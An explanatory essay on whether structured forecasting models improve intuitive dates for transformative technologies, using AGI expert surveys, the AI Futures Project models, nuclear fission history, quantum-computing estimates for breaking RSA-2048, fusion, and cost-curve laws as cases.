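# Can structured forecasting models improve intuitive dates for transformative technologies?

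## What an intuitive date is and what would count as improving it

Technology forecasting means predicting when a technology will exist and what it will be able to do. It is hardest for transformative technologies, those that would change how most people live and work, as electricity did, because few past cases resemble them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a much-disputed current example. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, defines AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Language models drafted most of the review, and human researchers checked it.

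Most dates for AGI begin as unaided estimates, in which a forecaster weighs the arguments in their head and names a year or a probability. A structured model instead computes the date from separately stated inputs using an explicit rule, so two people who accept the same rule and inputs must accept the same date.

One of the simplest such models appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by a group that forecasts AI progress. In late 2025, the leading AI companies' combined revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Suppose AGI has arrived once that revenue reaches $100 trillion a year, which would be most of the world's output. Revenue would have to grow 5,000-fold, which would take about six years at that rate (ln 5,000 ÷ ln 4.1 ≈ 6), so the model gives a date around the end of 2031.

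The starting revenue and the growth rate are measured from company data. The $100 trillion threshold is a guess, and the modellers say it is unclear what level of revenue would count as AGI. Lowering the threshold to $10 trillion brings the date forward by only about 1.6 years. Keeping the threshold but assuming that revenue only doubles each year pushes the date back to 2038. The date therefore depends heavily on whether a growth rate measured over a few years will hold for six more, which can't be determined from the data.

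### What a single year leaves out

A single year is a point estimate. It should be based on a probability distribution that gives the chance of the technology arriving in each possible year, with some probability that it never arrives. The median of that distribution is the year by which the forecaster gives the technology a 50% chance of having arrived.

In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures modellers, published three points of his own distribution for the arrival of the Automated Coder, the project's name for an AI able to replace an AI company's whole coding staff. He gave it a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. A colleague who put the same three chances at 2030, mid-2032 and 2036 would have a much narrower distribution, but both would say 2032 if asked for a single date.

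Lifland and his colleague give the same median date for the Automated Coder, but their forecasts are very different. Lifland thinks there is at least a one-in-ten chance that it arrives before 2028, and his colleague thinks the chance is smaller. She is 90% sure it will arrive by 2036, while his 90% date is 2085. These differences matter to anyone deciding what to do in 2028, or what to do if it has not arrived by 2050. Lifland's distribution is also very lopsided, with five years between his 10% point and his median and more than fifty between his median and his 90% point. An event that has not happened yet can come only a little earlier than expected, but it can come later by any amount.

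### How steady are unaided dates?

People have been collecting unaided dates for machine intelligence for more than fifty years. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that Donald Michie polled the audience of a London lecture series in 1972, and most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. It had not arrived by 2022, so they were right, but we can't tell from the poll whether they had good reasons.

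The best run of comparable answers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues. They asked about two milestones that sound almost the same:

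- "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for every occupation, machines could do the job better and more cheaply than human workers.

For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year at which the average reached 50%. That year is the survey's "median", which may differ from the date the middle respondent would have named.

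The averaged curve reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. These dates are 69 years apart but should be close together, since an occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks. The group's date therefore depends on whether the question asks about tasks or occupations. The figures don't show that any one researcher held both beliefs, because they come from different numbers of respondents (1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations).

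The gap appears in every round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, put full automation of labor 122 years away, in 2138. The figures for the newest round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Survey round | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
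| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates for tasks and occupations differ. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. The question about occupations came after a series of questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may make full automation feel further off. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation", or answered about adoption despite the instructions. Each of these explanations is plausible and would mean that the dates differed for reasons that have little to do with how fast AI is improving.

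The form of the question also affects the answer, even when the milestone stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of the respondents to name the years by which they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. They gave the other half a set of years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probability by each. The half who named years reached a 50% chance of machines doing every task after 17 years, and the half who named probabilities reached it after 34. Someone with a settled probability distribution in mind would describe the same curve either way. Nobody knows which form gives the more accurate answer. Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally, so their well-known 2047 date combines an earlier date and a later one.

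Analysts make further choices to produce the headline result. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that it takes judgement both to fit a curve to each answer and to combine the curves. Three points do not determine a whole distribution, so the researcher has to choose a family of curves to fill in the rest.

The surveys still have some use, because they show that researchers came to expect the milestone sooner. In 2022 the combined forecast for machines doing every task was 37 years, while in 2023 even the question form that produced later dates gave 34 years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that its questions were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so changes in wording cannot explain much of the movement between rounds.

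The size of the shift is harder to explain. The date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Yet over those same months, the researchers' dates for 32 narrower tasks, whose wording had barely changed, moved earlier by only 1.0 year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a survey from late 2019, reports a shift in the opposite direction. Respondents who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. Perhaps dates for the distant milestone reflect things that the narrow tasks don't capture. It is also possible that researchers have so little evidence for a date decades away that a change of mood can shift it by a decade.

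The 2024 round continued the movement, and Portfolio gives 2042 as its date for all tasks. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied, which left 1,580 usable respondents after people invited by mistake were removed. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, in a field where the forecasters discussed below changed their minds within weeks of a single report.

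### Five ways to improve a date

A structured model could improve on an unaided estimate in five separate ways. Its dates could be more accurate, its probabilities better calibrated, its answers consistent with one another, its reasoning open to inspection, and its dates and probabilities properly updated on new evidence. People who praise or attack forecasting models often mean only one of these but talk as if they meant all five.

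Accuracy means closeness to what actually happens, and measuring it for probabilities requires a scoring rule. A simple one is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 40%. If it arrives by then, the first scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the second scores 0.36. If it doesn't, the first scores 0.49 and the second scores 0.16. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

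The useful property of this rule is that exaggeration doesn't pay. Suppose a forecaster's real belief is q and she states p. The score she should expect is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She cannot change the last term, and the squared difference is smallest when p equals q, so she does best by stating what she believes. If she believes the probability is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90%, and 0.30 for stating 100%.

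The same rule can score a whole distribution over years. The distribution gives the probability that the technology arrives by the end of 2028, by the end of 2029 and so on, and each probability can be scored when its year ends. But all these scores depend on when one event happens, so ten years of them provide far less evidence about accuracy than ten forecasts of separate events.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. Two forecasters can be equally well calibrated but differ in accuracy. If 50 of 100 questions turn out yes, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 90% on 50 questions, 45 of which come true, and 10% on the other 50, 5 of which come true. The first has an average Brier score of 0.25 and the second has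 0.09, where lower is better, because only the second separated the likely events from the unlikely ones. Measuring calibration also requires many settled questions, and the arrival of AGI is a single question that is still open. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field.

Consistency can be checked today, and it is where the surveys do worst. A model that produces one curve can't give 17 years when asked for a year and 34 when asked for a probability, because both answers come from the same curve. This is a real but modest improvement over the survey answers, since a perfectly consistent model can still be forty years off.

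When the reasons for a date are visible, a critic can find the number she disagrees with, change it and see how the date moves. The AI Futures Project gives this as a main purpose of its modelling, since the alternative is to weigh everything "implicitly and all in our head". Even there, the reasoning is only partly visible. With Lifland's inputs, the model put the median for the Automated Coder in late 2030. He then moved his own median to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, and moved his 90% point from 2062 to 2085. He published his reasons for these changes, but no rule determined their size, so his final forecast combined a structured estimate with an unaided adjustment.

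Response to new evidence is the hardest of the five to judge, because a date that moves a lot may reflect learning or just instability. A good forecast moves in response to news, by an amount the forecaster could have stated beforehand. The AI Futures modellers' dates have moved in both ways. In December 2025 their expected date for full coding automation moved roughly three to five years later, and they said that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new data had. Then in November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded at once in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast among them, had previously given even odds that an AI able to replace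 all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all of them thought it would probably arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

The blogger thezvi, also responding to the same estimate in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of that milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He agreed with the direction of the change but complained that much of it was overdue, since AI companies had been describing their internal pace for months. If he is right, the modellers updated late despite having an explicit model.

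A method can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. Kokotajlo has said that one of his earlier forecasts, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was almost entirely intuition, and that his intuitions have served him well over the past decade. This is his own assessment, but he may be right, since an unaided forecaster can be accurate without giving other people any reasoning to inspect. Anyone can check every step of the revenue calculation above, but its result could still be far off.

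People care most about whether AGI forecasts are accurate, but nobody can check the accuracy of a predicted arrival date before AGI arrives. They can check forecasts of nearer milestones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts covering 18 months of AI progress and found that most groups of forecasters had expected too little. However, accuracy over 18 months doesn't guarantee accuracy over the following decade.

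So for now, the case for a model must rest largely on the other tests and on how well similar methods have done elsewhere. The AI Futures Project's model still depends on judgement, since only some of its inputs are based on data and the project calls the others "intuitive guesses". One of the most important inputs is the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

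A sceptic can therefore object that when nobody knows what a technology requires, a model only moves the unexplained intuition from the answer to the inputs. The sceptic can then ask whether the model's date deserves any more trust than the one the forecaster would have named without it.

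## Asking what established science already settles

This complaint, the relocation objection, is strongest for a technology that nobody yet knows how to build. It weakens when tested theory already explains how the technology would work and what it would need, because some of the model's inputs then come from physics or mathematics, and the forecaster cannot adjust them to fit her intuition.

Three questions help to tell these situations apart before anyone builds a model:

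1. Do scientists know the working principle, in the sense that a tested theory explains how the technology would do its job?
2. Does anyone measure a quantity that tracks progress towards it?
3. Can theory supply the threshold, meaning the level of that quantity at which the technology works?

### Turning a gap into a date

When all three answers are yes, most of the forecast is a short sum. Suppose the quantity now stands at L and grows by g orders of magnitude a year, where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. After t years it stands at L × 10^(gt). Setting that equal to the threshold T and solving for t gives

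years = log10(T / L) / g.

The revenue model described earlier has this form. Its 5,000-fold gap is 3.7 orders of magnitude and its growth rate is 0.61 orders of magnitude a year, which again gives about six years.

Because the date depends on the logarithm of the threshold, even a large error in the threshold moves the date by only a few years when growth is fast. Suppose the true threshold could be a thousand times (three orders of magnitude) higher or lower than the best guess. If the quantity grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the date moves by up to 3 / 0.5 = 6 years either way. At 1 order of magnitude a year, it moves by up to 3 years. This is probably the best argument for modelling a technology whose requirements are poorly understood, but it depends on fast growth. At 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, which is still 26% annual growth, the same uncertainty moves the date by up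 to 30 years either way.

Errors in the growth rate, by contrast, matter more when the gap is large. A gap of six orders of magnitude takes 12 years to close at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, 15 years at 0.4 and 10 years at 0.6. If the gap is only one order of magnitude, the same two errors move the date by a few months.

The absence of the technology is also evidence about the threshold. Suppose a forecaster guesses that the threshold is two orders of magnitude above today's level, give or take three. The bottom of that range is below today's level, and if the threshold were there, the technology should already exist. Since it doesn't, the forecaster should remove that part of the range and spread its probability over the rest, which moves her median date later.

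Forecasters who use the formula assume that some level of the quantity would be enough to produce the technology. If the technology also needs something else, the quantity can grow for centuries without producing it, so the question about the working principle comes first.

### Nuclear energy before and after fission

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had a good reason. Physicists could break up light nuclei by firing particles at them, but nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. Anyone who had extrapolated from the efficiency of those experiments would have agreed with him.

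The route that worked was a different one, the nuclear chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of it within weeks of Rutherford's speech, but he didn't know which element could sustain it. The answer came at the end of 1938 with the discovery of fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and frees more neutrons that can split others. In 1933 nobody could have put a sensible number into the gap formula, because nobody knew which quantity to measure.

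By the spring of 1940 physicists could calculate the threshold for a bomb. This was the critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Birmingham, had worked out a formula for it. For ordinary uranium the formula gave a critical mass of tons, which made a bomb look impractical. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) recounts how his colleague Otto Frisch then asked what would happen if they used only the lighter isotope, uranium-235. They calculated that its critical mass was about 600 grams.

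That answer was wrong by a factor of 77. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (Chadwick, 2021) gives the true figure for a bare sphere of pure uranium-235 as 46 kilograms and traces the error to one input. Frisch and Peierls took the fission cross-section, which measures how readily a fast neutron splits a nucleus, to be 10 barns, when the best modern value is 1.2. With a smaller cross-section, neutrons travel further before they split a nucleus, so the sphere has to be wider. Its mass grows with the cube of its width, so an eightfold error in the cross-section became a much larger error in the mass.

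Known physics also helped to catch the mistake. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron, knew of an American measurement on natural uranium that implied a cross-section of about 0.4 barns for uranium-235, which he suspected was too low. He also remembered that Niels Bohr expected the cross-section for fast neutrons not to exceed the geometrical size of the nucleus, about 1.7 barns. The modern value lies between these two figures. They gave Chadwick a range that excluded Frisch and Peierls's input, and he set up a programme at Liverpool to measure the cross-section properly.

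Established science can make a threshold calculable long before anyone calculates it well. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German uranium project, had access to the same theory of fission. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), he quoted critical masses from ten kilograms to several tons, depending on the occasion. When he heard about Hiroshima, he doubted the news because he could not imagine the Americans had obtained two tons of uranium-235.

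One good output doesn't show that the inputs are right, either. Frisch and Peierls also estimated how much energy a bomb would release. *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas* (2021) finds that their figure, equivalent to 10,000 tons of TNT, was within a factor of about two of the yields of both wartime bombs.

Physicists settled whether an atomic bomb would work long before they could say when one would be ready. In 1941 James Chadwick told American visitors that there was a 99% chance of an explosive reaction if someone could supply pure uranium-235. The date therefore depended on when factories could supply it. The United States eventually spent nearly $2 billion on the project and employed almost 130,000 people at its peak. At Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed, estimates of the critical mass rose and fell as new measurements came in. Chadwick describes the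 scientists' spirits rising and falling too, because each revision changed how much material the factories had to make. Los Alamos received substantial amounts of enriched uranium and plutonium only in late 1944 and 1945.

The formula shows roughly how much the original error mattered. The 600-gram figure was too low by a factor of 77, or 1.9 orders of magnitude. If production had grown tenfold a year, someone relying on that figure would have expected enough material about two years too early. That is a serious mistake in wartime, but it is small compared with Rutherford's.

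### A threshold that keeps falling

Quantum computing passes the three-question test more clearly than any other technology that people are still waiting for. Breaking RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, means finding the two prime factors of a number 2,048 binary digits long. Ordinary computers cannot do this in a reasonable time, but Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could.

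Such a machine computes with qubits, physical systems that hold quantum information and lose it easily. Researchers showed in 1995 and 1996 that a quantum computer can still run reliably if its error rate stays below a certain level. It does this by spreading each "logical" qubit over many unreliable physical ones. The principle is therefore known, and engineers report qubit counts and error rates. Anyone who specifies the algorithm and the error-correction method can calculate how many qubits the job needs.

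Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, built a forecast from these parts. They took about 4,100 logical qubits as the threshold for breaking RSA-2048. To measure progress, they multiplied a machine's physical qubits by an overhead factor,

f = [4 · log(√10 · p / p_L) / log(p_th / p) + 1]^(−2),

where p is the machine's error rate, p_th is the rate above which error correction fails (about 1%), and p_L is the error rate that a long computation can tolerate, which they set at 10^(−18). With p at 0.1%, the bracket equals 63, so each logical qubit takes 63² ≈ 3,970 physical ones and the whole task takes about 16 million. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% brings the bracket down to 30 and the total to 3.7 million. A forecaster without the theory would have no way of knowing that a tenfold improvement in one measure is worth a fourfold improvement in the other.

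They then fitted exponential trends to the record qubit counts and record error rates of superconducting machines and extended both. Their median date for breaking RSA-2048 was early 2050, with a 90% range from mid-2039 to mid-2058. Theory did not narrow this 19-year range, which came from having only 39 data points to fit. When they used only machines from 2014 onwards, the dates were much earlier, and they said this sensitivity reduced their confidence in the main result.

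Sevilla and Riedel warned that their model was optimistic in three ways, including its assumption that exponential progress would continue. But its fixed threshold of 4,100 logical qubits was pessimistic, because the number required later fell.

The standard estimate at the time, from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019), was 20 million physical qubits in a flat grid, each connected only to its neighbours. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) kept the same hardware assumptions and cut the number of qubits twentyfold. Much of the saving came from an approximate mathematical method, found by three French cryptographers in 2024, that factors an n-digit binary number with about n/2 logical qubits. Researchers had widely assumed that at least n were needed, because the arithmetic required a register that long.

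Their method used some 2 trillion Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation, compared with about 3 billion in the 2019 design. Gidney reduced the number to 6.5 billion. He also found a way to store each idle logical qubit in 430 physical qubits, while an active one takes 1,352. His design needs 1,409 logical qubits, about a third of the threshold in the 2020 forecast.

Gidney wrote that he saw no way to save another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware. Within a year other groups had changed them. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses more compact error-correcting codes, at the same error rate. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses single atoms that lasers can move, so that distant qubits can interact. The latest estimate comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*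 (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, October 2026). Most of that team works at the French company Alice & Bob, which builds superconducting "cat" qubits that strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% error rate |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
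| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | 0.1% error rate, denser codes |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | About 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms |
| Cain and colleagues, smallest designs | 11,000 to 14,000 | Years | Movable atoms |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with almost no bit flips |

Only the first two rows of this table describe the same kind of machine, so the table should not be read as one falling curve. The cat-qubit figure requires each qubit to go about 100 years without a bit flip, an error that turns a 0 into a 1. Pappalardo and colleagues acknowledge that even two months would be far longer than anything measured so far. If bit flips happen about once an hour instead, their estimate doubles to 45,000 qubits. The work has not yet been peer reviewed, according to ScienceAlert's *Encryption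 That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer*.

Newer estimates are not always lower. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (May 2026) proposes a much larger machine than the atomic designs published two months earlier, partly because the densest codes slow the computation down. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues point out that bolder assumptions about hardware produce lower estimates. They deliberately assumed only scaled-up versions of existing machines. They have also stopped publishing the details of their improved attacks, which may make it harder for outsiders to track changes in the threshold.

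A falling threshold changes the formula. If the hardware grows by g orders of magnitude a year and the requirement shrinks by d, the gap closes at g + d, so

years = log10(T / L) / (g + d).

Cain and colleagues say that the requirement has fallen by five orders of magnitude in two decades, which makes d about 0.25. They also report that atomic machines have run error-corrected computations on up to 500 qubits. Their own design uses 102,000 qubits, which is 2.3 orders of magnitude more. If qubit counts grew by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year (a rate chosen only for illustration), closing that gap would take 4.6 years if the requirement stayed fixed and 3.1 years if it kept falling at the same rate. The machine would also have to be accurate and fast enough.

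Theory limits how far the count of physical qubits can fall. The cat-qubit design uses 1,433 logical qubits, each of which needs at least one physical qubit. The count can therefore fall from 22,593 by at most another factor of 16, unless somebody finds an algorithm that uses fewer logical qubits. A forecaster who extended the past trend would predict a count below that limit in about five years.

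### Fusion: a known threshold and a missed date

For fusion power, the answer to all three questions is yes, but knowing the physical threshold may still do little to help predict the date. John Lawson, a British engineer, worked out in 1955 how dense and how hot a fusion fuel must be, and for how long, to release more energy than it loses. Physicists now usually multiply density, temperature and confinement time together. For the easiest fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, the product must reach about 3 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre.

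In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for developing fusion power under several levels of funding. The planners expected a demonstration power plant to be running by about 1990 with the most generous funding and by about 2005 with a moderate level. They did not expect the lowest level ever to lead to a working plant. Actual spending later fell below that level, and no fusion plant supplies electricity commercially today.

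The plan's dates were conditional on funding that it never received, though people often cite it as a failed forecast. In the formula's terms, the planners knew the gap, but the growth rate depended on budgets that Congress would set each year. We therefore can't tell from the history whether 1990 was achievable, but anyone who quoted that date without the budget attached to it would have been badly misled.

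Lawson's criterion also leaves out most of the engineering, including how to build walls that can survive years of neutron bombardment and how to make enough fuel. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, passing a famous break-even threshold. But the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid, about 100 times the fusion energy produced. Whether a forecaster counts the experiment as breaking even therefore depends on whether they include the electricity used to power the lasers.

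### Known rules against a single curve

When theory supplies the rules, a model can make calculations that no forecaster could do in her head. dynomight's blog post *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027* illustrates this with a projection of the Earth's temperature, one of two forecasts it compares. The models behind the projection track the atmosphere, clouds, ocean currents, ice, vegetation, land use and the economy, and how each affects the others. Scientists broadly understand the separate processes, but only a computer can follow them all at once.

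The other is AI 2027, a forecast by members of the AI Futures Project. In its main timelines model, the forecasters estimated how fast the time horizon of AI systems would grow and when it would pass a chosen length. dynomight argues that this is basically a guess about one line on a graph. The model has no separate variables for computing power, investment or better algorithms, so the mathematics adds little to what a person could see by looking at the data. dynomight thinks a formal model is worth building when the thing being forecast follows well-understood rules that interact in complicated ways. Climate fits that description, but the number of countries with nuclear weapons in 2105 doesn't, so for that question dynomight would rather trust a skilled forecaster who starts from the past rate and adjusts it.

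This criticizes the model's complexity more than its conclusion. dynomight likes the framing because it replaces an abstract argument about AGI with a question about real measurements. If someone accepts that a certain time horizon would mean AGI is close, errors in the forecasters' equations give her no reason to expect the measurements to stop rising.

The choice of threshold is a bigger problem, as dynomight's own forecast shows. It consists of 50 hand-drawn curves, each a plausible future for the time horizon. About 94% of them reach one month by 2050, with a median date of 2032. Only 54% reach ten years, with a stated median of 2037, but that median appears to leave out the curves that never reach the threshold. If all 50 curves count, the median date for ten years is after 2045. The AI 2027 forecasters considered both one month and ten years plausible thresholds, and on these curves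 the choice between them moves the median date by more than a decade.

### Where AGI stands

The working principle of AGI is only partly established. The human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, shows that general intelligence is physically possible. That makes AGI more plausible than faster-than-light travel, which established physics appears to forbid. But nobody can yet explain the brain well enough to say which of its features a machine would have to copy or how much computation would replace them.

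There are plenty of measured quantities, and one of them even follows a well-tested law. During training a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and researchers call its average prediction error the loss. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as models grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

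where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the number of pieces of text it learns from. Other researchers later refitted the data and got somewhat different constants.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion pieces of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times the computation and lowers the loss to 1.81. Engineers can use such predictions to plan training runs that cost many millions of dollars. But the formula doesn't show whether a model with a loss of 1.81 could run a laboratory, or whether any loss would be low enough for that. Scaling laws are regularities that researchers found in data, and they have no counterpart to Lawson's criterion, which is calculated from the energy a fuel gains and loses.

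So established science does not supply a threshold for AGI. Forecasters have proposed levels of revenue, training computation and time horizon, all chosen by judgement. The AI Futures modellers are not even sure that any finite time horizon would be enough. The uncertainty about AGI therefore goes further than that of Frisch and Peierls, who had the wrong number for a quantity they knew to be decisive.

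### Can anyone date a missing discovery?

Some critics conclude that AGI timelines are not worth modelling. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine must also be able to learn how the physical world behaves, remember, and plan, and that today's methods don't provide these abilities. If he is right, the date depends on discoveries that nobody has made, and trends in language model performance are little help in predicting when those discoveries will come.

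Critics in online forums have pressed this point hardest. One asks how good a program would have to be at the board game Go before anyone expected it to bake a croissant. No level of skill would be enough, because skill at Go doesn't measure the ability to bake. The same critic asks why a missing breakthrough should come in the early 2030s rather than the 2070s or the 2130s, and knows of no record of people successfully predicting when new basic science will arrive. Rutherford's mistake supports this doubt, as does Szilard's experience in 1933, when he could describe a chain reaction but had no idea when someone would find an element that could sustain one.

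The argument also counts against confident scepticism. This critic puts the chance of AGI within ten years at well under 0.05%, while conceding that the number is a subjective guess. That is too confident if nobody can date the missing discovery. Nobody had discovered fission seven years before the bombing of Hiroshima, so a technology can be less than ten years away even when it depends on a discovery that nobody has made.

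The other side replies that a trend can already include discoveries. By 2019, people had spent two decades finding ways to use fewer qubits, and the total required had fallen at a fairly steady rate. Nobody could have predicted then that three cryptographers would find a way round the supposed minimum number of logical qubits, but a forecaster who allowed for further, unspecified savings would have done better than one who held the threshold fixed. Likewise, AI researchers made many discoveries during the period that today's trends cover, and someone who extends those trends assumes only that discoveries will keep coming at a similar rate.

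Recent evidence favours this reply, at least over short periods. In early 2025 some sceptics pointed to visual puzzles that people found easy but on which the best models scored below 5%. Models have since improved greatly on such puzzles. Todd's check of forecasts, described earlier, showed that most groups had underestimated progress over 18 months. The latest estimates from METR also suggested that progress at one leading company had sped up. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that current methods have already reached their limits.

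But it doesn't prove that nothing is missing. If AGI needs an ability that the benchmarks don't measure, scores could keep rising without it. Trends also break. Sevilla and Riedel cite a review of 37 technological trends that found a clear discontinuity in 32% of them. The disagreement is about whether the remaining discoveries resemble the steady run of savings in quantum algorithms or the single discovery of fission, and we can't tell which from a trend that has held so far.

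A model can at least make that disagreement explicit. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there was maybe a 30% or 40% chance that the current approach would run out within a few years. If a forecaster uses 35% and assumes that AGI comes much later in those cases, her trend forecast applies with 65% probability. The overall chance of AGI then reaches 50% only when the trend forecast alone reaches 0.5 / 0.65 = 77%, so her overall median is the 77th percentile of her trend-based distribution. If she raises the 35% above 50%, the trend alone can't give her a median, and her median depends on how long the missing discovery takes. The 35% is a guess, but LeCun and Kokotajlo could argue about it directly.

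### Judging each input separately

These forecasts combine established knowledge with uncertain assumptions in different proportions. The cat-qubit estimate combines an algorithm that mathematicians have analysed in detail with a qubit lifetime that nobody has come close to achieving. The 1976 fusion plan combined an established criterion with a guess about politics. Even the revenue model for AGI has a starting point that accountants can check. The proportions can also change within a single field. According to Sevilla and Riedel, forecasts of a young technology rest mainly on educated guesses, sometimes with help from basic physics, and then mainly on past trends as data accumulate.

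It therefore makes more sense to apply the relocation objection to each input than to the whole model. For every number, a critic can ask whether someone derived it from tested theory, measured it or guessed it. She can then use the gap formula to see how far an error in a guess would move the date. If a threshold is off by a factor of ten, the date moves by one year when the quantity grows tenfold a year, and by ten years when it grows by 26% a year. With tenfold growth, she should spend her time checking the growth rate and whether the measured trend will last.

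## Forecasting from a measured trend: models compared with experts

The growth rate is easiest to check for technologies with a long price record, such as solar panels. Researchers can forecast the price by extending the trend, ask experts for their forecasts, and compare both with what manufacturers charge a few years later. They have now run such tests on dozens of technologies.

### Two rules for falling costs

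Most of these tests use one of two rules. Moore's law takes its name from Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, the rule is that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p(0) · e^(−rt),

where p(t) is the cost after t years and r is the rate of improvement. For solar modules, the panels without their installation, r has been about 0.10 since 1980.

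Theodore Wright proposed the other rule in 1936, after studying the cost of building aircraft. Under Wright's law, cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made:

p = b · x^(−w),

where x is cumulative production, b is the cost of the first unit and w measures how strongly cost responds to experience. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The usual explanation is that people get better at making something by making more of it.

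If Moore's law is right, costs fall with time whatever anyone does, while under Wright's law a government can make them fall sooner by paying for more production. Past data rarely show which law is right, because if production grows exponentially, so that x = e^(gt), cost under Wright's law falls at the rate wg a year, which is Moore's law with r = wg.

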